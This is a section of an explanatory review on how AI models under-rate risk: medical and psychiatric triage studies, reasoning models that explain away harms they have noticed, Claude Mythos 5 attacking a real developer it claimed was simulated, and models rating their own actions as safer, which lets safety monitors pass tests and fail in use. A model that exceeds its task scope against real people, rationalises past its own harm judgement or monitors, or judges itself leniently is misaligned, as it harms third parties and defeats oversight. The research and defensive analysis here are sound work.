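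### Medical triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, *Nature Medicine* published a peer-reviewed test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient cases and had three physicians use clinical guidelines to assign each one of four urgency levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played the symptoms down.

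ChatGPT Health rated emergencies too low in 33 of 64 responses (51.6 percent), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It rated non-urgent cases too high in 83 of 128 responses (64.8 percent), though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each appeared once with test results and once without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these would have lowered the share of emergencies rated too low from 52 percent to about 17 percent.

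The high figures at both ends of the scale could come from a model that merely favours the middle, since a top-level case can only be misrated downward and a bottom-level case only upward. They therefore don't show a lean in either direction. Cases where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels are more informative. In those, ChatGPT Health picked the less urgent option 60.8 percent of the time, and 72.7 percent when the choice was between the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours. So it leaned downward where it had a choice, although nearly all these answers were acceptable.

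Reassuring information also changed its labels, but not always in the wrong direction. Test results cut the share of non-urgent cases rated too high from 95.3 to 34.4 percent. In emergencies, the share rated too low was 56.2 percent with test results and 46.9 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When friends or family played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the share of changed labels rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. About half of the changes (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care, though Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as most of them.

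The most worrying result came from what was in effect a paired test of ChatGPT Health, which sometimes shows a crisis-line banner to users who mention suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide, so the banner should have appeared either way.

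Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a preprint, gave the 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one basic version of each case and changed the format of the question and answer. On the same four emergency cases, the share of responses rated too low was:

- 17 percent with the original wording, which required a single letter from A to D
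- 21 percent when the case read like a patient's own message but the model still had to answer with a letter
- 50 percent when the model could answer the patient's message in its own words

Every low rating in the last group was a recommendation to be seen the same day. Same-day care falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now", and the models that converted the answers into letters chose the lower level. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report.

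Models can also do better in free text. In another asthma case, written by language models under a physician's direction, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24 percent of trials when they had to answer with a letter, and in every trial when they could write freely. So the answer format can produce under-labelling or hide it, depending on the case and the model. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health, so the study doesn't rule out under-labelling there. In the published data for the same basic versions, ChatGPT Health rated one of the four emergencies too low.

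In psychiatry, by contrast, chatbots mostly erred by rating risk too high. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, also a preprint, covers 112 written cases spread evenly over four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated emergencies too low 23 times out of 415. The other 763 of their 786 errors were too urgent, so no chatbot rated a non-emergency too low, even though the two middle levels allowed errors in both directions. Every chatbot erred toward too much urgency overall.

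The chatbots rated the 23 missed emergencies one level too low and reported high confidence in every case, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors. In their explanations, they often wrote that the patient was getting much worse, then cited the lack of a standard warning sign such as active suicidal intent.

Smaller tests can look more reassuring than they are. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the UK National Health Service's online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one. But a chatbot that missed a third of emergencies would have about a 13 percent chance of recognising all five. Both chatbots also rated a kidney infection too high.

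### A judge with no clear lean

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), a mental-health study, provides the best evidence against a general tendency to rate risks too low. It used a model to score chatbots' replies to people who might be in crisis, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). A model that scores too high on this scale is underestimating the risk.

The researchers compared three candidate judges with two experts and chose GPT-4o-mini because its scores were closest to the experts' on average. It scored replies higher than the experts did in 23.5 percent of comparisons and lower in 20.7 percent. It was more often too lenient compared with one expert and more often too strict compared with the other. The experts' disagreements with each other were more one-sided. One gave the higher score in 33.2 percent of cases and the other in 6.8 percent.

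So a model can judge risk without noticeably overrating or underrating it. But the researchers had picked the best of three models, and another candidate, Llama 4 Scout, was clearly lenient, scoring replies higher than the experts did in 34.7 percent of comparisons and lower in 7.1 percent. If they had used it, they would probably have found fewer harmful replies in the main study, where GPT-4o-mini gave the lowest score to 0.26 to 2.79 percent of replies, depending on the chatbot.

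GPT-4o-mini's errors as a judge roughly cancel out on average, but it still makes many of them. Its scores were within one point of the experts' scores 84.2 percent of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 95.3 percent of the time. If it passes a chatbot's harmful reply to a person in crisis, its errors in the other direction don't protect that person.

### What the cases share

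In most of these settings, models did better when the danger was obvious than when they had to infer it. They recognised a careless deletion in a summary that mentioned the carelessness, but often missed it in the full record. ChatGPT Health recognised a stroke, but not an asthma attack that was dangerous because it was likely to get worse. GPT-5 overlooked harmful detail in educational answers. The psychiatric chatbots rated the risk lower when a standard warning sign was missing.

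This could also explain why the same model errs in both directions. If it responds mainly to the usual signs of danger, it will flag safe text that contains them and miss dangerous text that doesn't. GPT-5's errors on responses and GPT-4o's errors on attacks and accidents both fit this pattern. But this is only a plausible reading of separate studies, none of which tested the same models across all these settings.

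The results can't be combined into one rate of under-labelling because the studies count different things. Tang and colleagues' figure is a share of risky records, Hu and colleagues' is a share of harmful labels across four categories, and the triage figures are shares of emergencies. The mental-health figures cover all the replies that the experts scored, harmful or not. The reference labels also come from different sources, including physicians with guidelines, content annotators, and a language model whose choices the researchers checked by hand.

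Even within medicine, studies define errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that isn't limited to language models, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 percent. The lowest rate may be partly due to that study's stricter definition, which was based on harm, so the tool it tested isn't necessarily safer than the others.

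The choice of cases matters at least as much. Researchers looking for weaknesses include difficult cases, and nobody knows how often such cases come up in real use. Combining the emergencies from the ChatGPT Health and psychiatric studies gives 56 of 479 rated too low, or 11.7 percent, but that figure mostly reflects the psychiatric study, which had more than six times as many emergency trials.

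## How does a model argue itself out of a risk it has noticed?

In benign reframing, the model notices the danger and often writes it down, whereas many of the errors described so far happened because the danger was hard to spot. Reasoning models work through a request in writing before they answer, so researchers can follow how the model comes to dismiss the risk.

In an invented case, an employee asks an office assistant to open a colleague's personnel file. The company's rule rates such requests high. The model's reasoning might go like this:

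1. It names the danger. Personnel files are confidential, and the employee may have no right to see this one.
2. It supposes an innocent purpose. The employee is probably standing in for someone in human resources.
3. It restates the request in milder terms. A member of the human resources team needs to look up a record.
4. It labels that request low and opens the file.

A label of low would be reasonable for the request in step 3, but the employee never made that request, and the message doesn't mention human resources. Someone who checked only whether step 4 follows from step 3 would miss the error.

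### Learning excuses from maths problems

Yong and Bach found this pattern in nine openly available reasoning models, including three from the s1.1 series, two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and a small Nvidia model. Developers had made them by further training ordinary models on mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of the test prompts before this training and to most of them afterwards.

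Nothing in the training material was harmful. The s1.1 models learned from only 1,000 worked problems, and the researchers found that none contained the usual excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". So the models didn't simply copy the excuses from those examples. The pattern also appeared whether developers had trained the models with worked examples, rewards for correct answers, or both.

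To find the excuses, the researchers had GPT-5 read the reasoning sentence by sentence and mark where a model explained a harm away. They checked its marks against 250 pieces of reasoning, nearly 8,300 sentences, that they had marked by hand. GPT-5 caught 93.0 percent of the pieces that contained an excuse, and 93.9 percent of the pieces it flagged contained one.

Depending on the model, 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that contained at least one excuse. The models supposed that the user might be a researcher or a student, treated the request as fiction, imagined a possible benefit, or speculated about legal exceptions.

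In more than 85 percent of these cases, the model had also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. A high figure is to be expected, because GPT-5's instructions defined an excuse as something a model writes when it clearly understands the harm. The researchers limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, a few hundred words, so the rates might differ with longer reasoning.

The researchers then looked inside one of the models, s1.1-7B, to see what an excuse changes. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some concepts correspond to a direction in them. The researchers compared activations under opposite instructions and found one direction for complying with a request and another for perceiving it as harmful. In 102 hand-marked cases, an excuse raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by an average of 2.9.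 When they made the model rewrite the same sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the scores barely changed (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harm).

An excuse therefore seems to affect the state from which the model writes its next sentence. But this comparison measured internal scores, not final answers. In another experiment, the researchers artificially raised the perceived harm just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. This shows that perceived harm influences the answer, but the same increase might have produced refusals without any excuse. And s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards complying at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.

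### How much of the problem is reframing?

Mao and colleagues divided models' reasoning into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. They gave the models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests. One model judged whether each answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had identified a risk in the first stage.

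In nearly 80 percent of the unsafe answers, the model had identified the risk and then overridden its judgement. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7 percent. In most of these cases the model answered with a warning added, and in most of the rest it reframed the request as benign. In 2 to 5 percent, complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt led the model to a wrong conclusion.

Benign reframing made up 40.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's overrides, or about 38 percent of its unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.409), which is well within the range that Yong and Bach found for excuses. The two papers therefore agree more closely on this measure than in their headline figures. However, Yong and Bach used blunt requests that offered no innocent explanation, whereas a disguised prompt may supply one, so some of the reframing in the other study may have begun with the user's cover story.

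A later study casts some doubt on how often models argue themselves out of a risk. Kakkar and colleagues examined 1,018 pieces of harmful reasoning from four open models and located the first sentence in each that began to carry out the harmful task. In 70 percent of cases, the five sentences before it contained neither a word of caution nor an excuse.

But five sentences is a short stretch in reasoning that runs to 56 sentences on average. The same reasoning contained nearly three sentences per request that acknowledged a risk, so in many cases the model may have noticed the danger much earlier or much later. Excuses were rare by comparison. Only about one sentence in 40 recast either the user as innocent or the task as acceptable. (One may be enough, of course.)

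### Newer models

These models are all small or old. The most detailed evidence on recent ones comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. During one of its cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and its reasoning described the developer as simulated. Describing the target this way has the same effect as a low risk label, even though the model wasn't choosing between low, medium and high.

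Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated replies from the internet. They inserted up to 16 facts into the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

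They also asked the models whether the developer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument in the replies that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must be solvable and that this was the only way left to solve it, so the developer must be part of the exercise.

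Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had little information about the training. Their interpretation also calls for caution because the developer was real, so only the false conclusion that the developer was simulated needed bad arguments. A stricter test would include simulated targets and count the bad arguments for calling them real.

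Later Anthropic models did much better in a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models suspected more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much their judgement had improved.

Reasoning does not by itself lower risk labels. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites, using pairs of nearly identical tasks, one harmful and one harmless. Without reasoning first, models judged that 62 to 73 percent of harmful tasks and 38 to 44 percent of harmless ones should be stopped. Reasoning raised recall to 90 to 97 percent and lowered the false-positive rate to 9 to 15 percent. But when the same models carried out the tasks themselves, they still confirmed harmful actions. Longer reasoning also doesn't remove self-attribution bias.

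How a model reasons about a risk seems to matter more than whether it mentions the risk. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), another test of agents, unsafe actions fell most sharply when models went from noticing a risk to assessing it explicitly. Mao and colleagues found models overriding their first judgement at this assessment stage. Even so, some models in *AURA-Eval* described the consequences of an action and then carried it out.

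### Training the excuses away

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from scratch on its 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. Harmful answers fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent on blunt requests and from 90.7 to 19.7 percent on disguised ones. The model lost no ability on maths and science tests. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, using 20 times as many safety examples helped only slightly more with disguised requests, so the examples probably need to include disguised requests.

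About 37 percent of the retrained model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The training had made the model less inclined to comply, so it could write an excuse and refuse anyway.

Mao and colleagues tried to repair the faulty reasoning directly, with a method called Chain-of-Guardrail. It starts with a model's own reasoning about harmful requests, drawn from a set of 15,000. A classifier identifies the type of error, and the model then corrects it in one of two ways. "Safety Recomposition" keeps the part where the model noticed the risk and rewrites the analysis and the decision. "Safety Backtrack" keeps all the original reasoning and adds a passage that identifies the mistake. The researchers then train the model on the corrected versions.

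The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, alongside SafeKey, an earlier method of safety training.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Harmful answers, Sorry-Bench (requests a model should refuse) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | Average score on maths, science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 35.2% | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 20.0% | 7.3% | 75.0 |
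| Safety Backtrack | 14.8% | 8.8% | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 7.3% | 3.2% | 84.9 |

Safety Recomposition did best on both sets of requests and cost the model less than one point of ability. (SafeKey did better on one set of automatically generated attacks, with 10 percent harmful answers against 17.)

Safety Backtrack works only if the model reads the faulty reasoning as context during training but isn't trained to produce it. Without this precaution, the smaller Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8.0 to 22.4 percent. Apparently a model can learn the faulty reasoning even when a correction directly follows it.

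Both papers measured side effects mainly as lost ability in maths, science and code. Their main results don't show how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so some of the improvement might come from over-labelling.

### When the benefit of the doubt is right

A model is often right to assume that a user means well. Most people who ask how to "kill" a Python process want to stop a program, and a model that took the word literally would be no use to them. The refusals of network defenders described earlier happened because models gave too little credit to an honest purpose. Treating every charitable assumption as an error would do more harm than the relabelling it was meant to prevent.

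A fair reading differs from an invented excuse in whether the innocent purpose has support in the conversation. The rule for updating odds explains why this matters:

odds of harm after = odds of harm before × (chance of the evidence if the request is harmful ÷ chance of the evidence if it is innocent)

Suppose that one in four requests like the employee's is improper, so the odds that this one is improper are 1 to 3. If the employee quotes a human resources ticket, and honest employees do that three times as often as snoopers, the odds fall to 1 to 9, a risk of 10 percent. If the model merely assumes a ticket exists, it has no new evidence, because it could assume the same about a snooper. The odds stay at 1 to 3 and the risk at 25 percent.

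Most users are innocent, which is a good reason for a lower label, but that fact belongs in the model's initial estimate. A model that starts with a sensible estimate for this kind of request and then lowers it because "the user is probably honest" counts the same fact twice. The objection is also weak against Yong and Bach's results, because they chose unambiguously harmful requests.

Järviniemi and colleagues applied much the same test to Mythos 5. They rejected an argument if the developer being a real person would explain the model's observation equally well.

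A model's assumption that everything is simulated can be reasonable at first and stop being so as contrary evidence accumulates. This happened in three similar incidents that Anthropic investigated, where Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One of the models, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that the system it had broken into was probably real, according to TechSpot, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. In the UK test, the assumption had less support from the start because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out.

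Details that support an innocent purpose may be false. A snooper, for example, can invent a ticket number. A reader can check the conversation to see whether the model made up the purpose, but often can't tell whether the user did. If the potential harm is serious enough, even a 10 percent risk may justify a high label.

### Comparing the reasoning with the label

This suggests a simple check on a model's risk labels. A person or a second model reads the reasoning and does the following:

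1. Record the highest risk that the reasoning names at any point.
2. Compare it with the final label.
3. If the label is lower, find the fact that the model used to lower it.
4. Look for that fact in the conversation or in the results of the agent's tools. If it isn't there, restore the higher label.

If the bookkeeper's agent rated the deletion as medium risk because it assumed there were backups that nobody had mentioned, the check would change the label back to high and the software would ask her. If she had written that the originals were on the archive drive, the check would leave the label at medium.

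The check looks for a drop in the label, which works better than looking for excuses alone. A search for excuses would have flagged more than a third of the safe answers from Yong and Bach's retrained model, even though the model had refused. The simpler question may also be easier for a second model to answer. GPT-5 was good at detecting whether reasoning contained an excuse, but when Kakkar and colleagues had older general models sort sentences into 16 kinds of behaviour, the best scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

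The check has nothing to compare if the reasoning never mentions a risk. In the recreated attacks, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model, so the check would have had nothing to compare in at least 43 percent of each model's attacking runs. The check would also miss a case that *Chain of Risk* describes, in which the reasoning looked fairly harmless because the prompt presented the request as part of a game, and the harm appeared only in the answer.

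The excuse can also convince the checker. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring model would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning justified its actions. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models justified themselves more and more as training pushed them to act against their written principles. The researchers' main judge detected the increase, but they had first tried a small Llama model as the judge and disagreed with a large share of its verdicts. The fourth step of the check is meant to help with this by having the checker look for a particular fact instead of deciding whether the argument sounds reasonable.

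Finally, the written reasoning may not have produced the label. *SEAM* makes this point about agents that described a harm and confirmed the action anyway, and s1.1-7B leaned towards complying before it had written any excuse. A model may choose a low label first and write the reason afterwards. In that case, removing the excuse would not change the label, but restoring the higher label would still stop the action.

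## Do models rate their own actions as safer than the same actions by others?

A model can also rate a risk too low without writing an excuse for it. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent proposes deleting "old_exports". The software could ask it in the same conversation how risky that is, or copy the command into a new conversation and ask the same model there. The deletion is the same in both cases, but Khullar and colleagues found that the two labels often differ, and that the label is usually lower when the action appears in the model's own part of the conversation. This is called self-attribution bias. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, and the researchers found it in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming.

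### The real author and the apparent one

A chat consists of turns by a user and turns by an assistant, and anything in an assistant turn looks like the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues used this to vary who *seemed* to have written an action. They compared three formats:

- Fresh context: a new conversation opens with a user's message that contains the action and asks for a rating. This is the baseline.
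- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.
- Later turn: the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers also varied who had actually written the action. The model rated its own action in the on-policy tests and an action by another model or a person in the off-policy tests. The researchers could paste an off-policy action into an assistant turn so that it looked like the model's own, or show the model its own action in a user's message. If the rating changes when the same action appears in a different format, the quality of the action can't be the reason.

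The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2024 and 2025, on four main sets of tasks. They give the number of models as ten but list eleven.

| Task | What the model rates | Real author of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in real software | Whether the code change is correct | The model itself, or another model |
| The same, with comments planted in the code that encourage insecure changes | Security risk, or whether to approve the change | The model itself, or another model |
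| Using a computer, in 200 scenarios, half of them with phishing or scam emails | Risk | Never the model itself |
| Handling a company's email, with the chance to leak confidential documents | Risk | The model itself |

For the bug fixes, the researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong answers would be common. For the second set, they kept only code changes in which the model had followed the planted comment and introduced a vulnerability, so this set can be used to measure missed risks but not false alarms.

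### How far the ratings moved

The bug fixes give the clearest result because software tests show which changes work. The model's ratings separated working changes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated its own change in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Given one working and one broken change, the model would rank the broken one higher about 1 percent of the time in a fresh context and about 11 percent of the time in the same turn.

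The models' ratings rose more for broken changes than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating, the simplest remedy for the essay graders described earlier, wouldn't restore the gap between them.

An AUROC of 0.99 is suspiciously high for a judge that can't run the tests. Gabriel Wu, an alignment researcher, commented on the researchers' online summary that nearly every judge seemed to score GPT-5's code below that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and he wondered how informative the ratings were. He didn't think this undermined the main finding, and it probably doesn't, because the formats are compared on the same code.

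With the planted comments, models rated the insecure changes as less risky and approved them more often when the changes were their own. In one setting, approval became five times as likely.

Some ratings went from one end of the scale to the other. In the email tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own. Such reversals were infrequent, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Part of that imbalance may be because many of the actions in these tests were dangerous, so few ratings started low enough to jump to the top.

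Every model showed the bias in some setting, though not necessarily in all of them, and the essay results are confusing. Khullar and colleagues report that models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own. But their ranking of ten models by average shift lists only three as lenient towards themselves and seven as harsher, led by Gemma 3 at 2.42 points out of 10. Either the harsh shifts were rarer but much larger, or the ranking has its signs reversed.

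The computer-use results exclude cases where a model substituted a safer action or refused to accept that it had taken the harmful one. A model that refuses to accept that it took an action would presumably have rated that action as risky, so excluding these cases probably makes the bias look larger than it would be in use.

### The 2025 version

Khullar's group had already reported the effect in a shorter workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025). In 65 high-risk computer scenarios, the models first rated an action such as clicking a phishing link. The researchers then made them take the action and asked again. The average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 in a later turn. If the software stopped any action rated 70 or above, an action with those average ratings would be stopped beforehand and let through afterwards. (The abstract calls this "20% less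 risky", but 20 points off 82 is about 25 percent.)

In another test from the same paper, models rated each option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, then rated them all again. In one set of 1,000 questions, none of the options was correct, yet the models became highly confident in their answers after giving them. That confidence can't have come from knowing the right answer.

Which format is worse depends on the measure. Both versions of the paper say that the effect is strongest in the same turn, and the AUROC figures for code support this. But the phishing ratings fell by 20.4 points in a later turn and 15.6 in the same turn, and approvals of insecure code also rose most in a later turn. Because the effect appears in both formats, a developer can't avoid it by choosing one over the other.

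### What makes the bias stronger

Telling a model who wrote a piece of insecure code made little difference to how it rated the code. Khullar and colleagues put the code in a user's message and either said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't name an author. For any one model, the average ratings in these three cases were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the model had produced the code in its own turn. So the bias depends mainly on the conversation implying that the model wrote the code, rather than on a statement that it did.

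The effect also depends on which model actually wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the code appeared in Sonnet's own turn. GPT-5's AUROC on the same code fell to 0.89 and 0.92. GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a fresh context, so it isn't simply a worse judge. Across many pairs of models, the largest shifts were mostly where the judge and the author were the same model.

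The computer-use scenarios are an exception. The models hadn't chosen any of those actions, yet their risk ratings still fell sharply when the actions were presented as their own. So an on-policy setting makes the bias stronger, but the bias can also appear in off-policy settings.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the insecure code didn't consistently reduce the bias, though the bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was longer. The researchers' explanation is that the software removes the hidden reasoning from the conversation, so what remains is no longer quite what the model produced, which makes the test slightly off-policy.

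### How a monitor can pass its test and fail in use

Developers usually test a monitor on fixed examples because a model's own dangerous actions are rare, and collecting dangerous actions from elsewhere and reusing them is much easier. Even Khullar and colleagues had to plant comments in the code to get enough of the model's own dangerous actions.

Suppose a developer collects dangerous commands from another company's agent, pastes each into an assistant turn, and asks the model how risky the command is. The ratings are spread evenly from 6 to 10, so a threshold of 7 catches 75 percent of the commands. In use, the model rates commands it has just proposed, and its ratings are two points lower, about the size of the drop in the phishing scenarios. The ratings now run from 4 to 8, so the same threshold catches 25 percent. The developer can't detect this from the false-positive rate, because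 harmless commands were already below the threshold.

The test failed because it copied the format of real use, but the model hadn't written the actions it was rating. A better test lets the agent work, saves the actions it proposes, and has the model rate each one twice, once as a follow-up question and once in a fresh context. This is the paired test described earlier, so it still needs reference labels to show which rating is better. Khullar and colleagues had an independent check only for the bug fixes. In their other on-policy tests, they treated the fresh-context rating as the standard, which is reasonable for known leaks and vulnerabilities but wouldn't be for every action.

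A developer who has to use fixed examples could check whether the model notices that it didn't write them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with eight models, asking each whether it wrote all its earlier turns or whether someone had inserted text. If the model can tell, a test on inserted text is weak evidence of how it will judge its own actions.

### Is it just a liking for familiar text?

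Older research examines self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. The 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* linked it to how well a model recognises its own writing. Other researchers proposed a simpler explanation based on familiarity. A model can easily predict its own text, and it may rate predictable text more highly whoever wrote it.

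Self-preference differs from self-attribution bias because it compares different answers. A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and researchers disagree about how much real bias remains after allowing for this. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues, whose study is described below, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes roughly 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges being unsure about hard items. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge and still found self-preference. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for a coding test but only 1.03 for a health test.

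Models rated their own code normally when it arrived in a user's message. The code is just as familiar there, so familiarity alone can't explain what Khullar and colleagues found. In their online discussion, the researchers add that models judging in a fresh context were barely more lenient towards their own work than towards other models' work.

Familiarity could still contribute in combination with the format, since the bias is strongest when the model wrote the code and the code also appears in its own turn.

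Models' recognition of their own outputs seems to explain the bias better. In the rubric study, the judge showed stronger self-preference for outputs it identified as its own. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* describes an experiment in which extra training made a model better at recognising its own outputs, and it then favoured its own wrong answers three times as often. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own text after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. None of these experiments measured risk labels in different formats, so recognition is a plausible but unproven cause of self-attribution bias.

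### Other explanations

Ratings barely changed when a fresh prompt told the model that it had written the code. If the model rated its own actions as safer because it reasoned that it wouldn't have proposed a dangerous one, that prompt should have changed the ratings more.

One commenter on the researchers' summary suggested that part of the effect might come from the content appearing twice in the conversation, or from the exchange leading up to it. If so, another model's code should also be rated more favorably when it appears in the same place. It mostly wasn't, which counts against this explanation for code. The explanation remains possible for the computer-use scenarios, where actions by others were also rated more favorably in that position.

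Commitment is harder to rule out as an explanation. People tend to defend a choice once they have made it, and a model may have learned to do the same because people rarely write that something they have just done was reckless. This would explain why the assistant turn matters so much, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code so accurately when it appeared there, unless the effect also requires the model to recognise the work as its own.

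Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether a model will defend a choice it never made. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, then attributed a different answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o switched to the planted answer 91 percent of the time when told it was its own earlier answer, 44 percent when told it was the user's, and 17 percent when told it was another AI's. In the five newer models, the gap between "your answer" and "another AI's answer" was 5 to 27 percentage points. Telling a model that it already chose an answer can therefore change its judgement, but much less in newer models. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, models may be easier to sway on them than on factual questions, such as whether a command deletes the only copy of a file.

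Training may produce the commitment. The 2025 workshop paper suggests that developers train models to behave like coherent agents, and that this coherence distorts the models' judgement of themselves. The idea is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after such training, which the experiments don't do.

Familiarity alone therefore cannot explain the data, and simple trust in the author is an unlikely explanation. Commitment and training for consistency both remain possible, and recognition probably plays a part in each.

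### Does the word "your" matter after all?

The finding that stated authorship changes little needs some qualification. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with material that no model had written. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated one another's choices from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

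When judges weren't told which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The selections differed enough by model that a simple classifier identified the right one 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. But these differences may have been too faint for the judges to notice, so the result is only modest evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference.

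The researchers then described selections to the judges as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was described as the judge's own, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this effect. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections described as its own without reliably lowering those attributed to another model, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the latter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), an earlier series of 72 experiments, similarly found that models' preferences followed the identity that the researchers assigned them, even when it was false.

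The numbers are fairly close to those of Khullar and colleagues, even though the findings appear to conflict. A shift of 0.43 is about 7 percent of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5 percent of a 0-to-10 scale. Ratings "within half a point" of each other could therefore still include a small effect of this kind. The tasks also differ, because the quality of a story idea is more a matter of taste than the security of code.

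Telling a judge that work is its own can also lower some of its ratings. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the judges rated proposals labelled as their own higher for novelty and excitement but lower for feasibility. We can't infer from this which way a risk label would move, so it is sensible to leave the author out of any prompt that asks for one.

### Newer models

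Khullar and colleagues used short, simple prompts. They didn't test long sessions in which an agent takes many steps, or sessions in which the software replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary. If an action appears only in a summary, it may no longer look like something the model did, and the bias might weaken. They also had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without prompting. The models they tested are at least a year old, so the size of the bias in current ones is uncertain.

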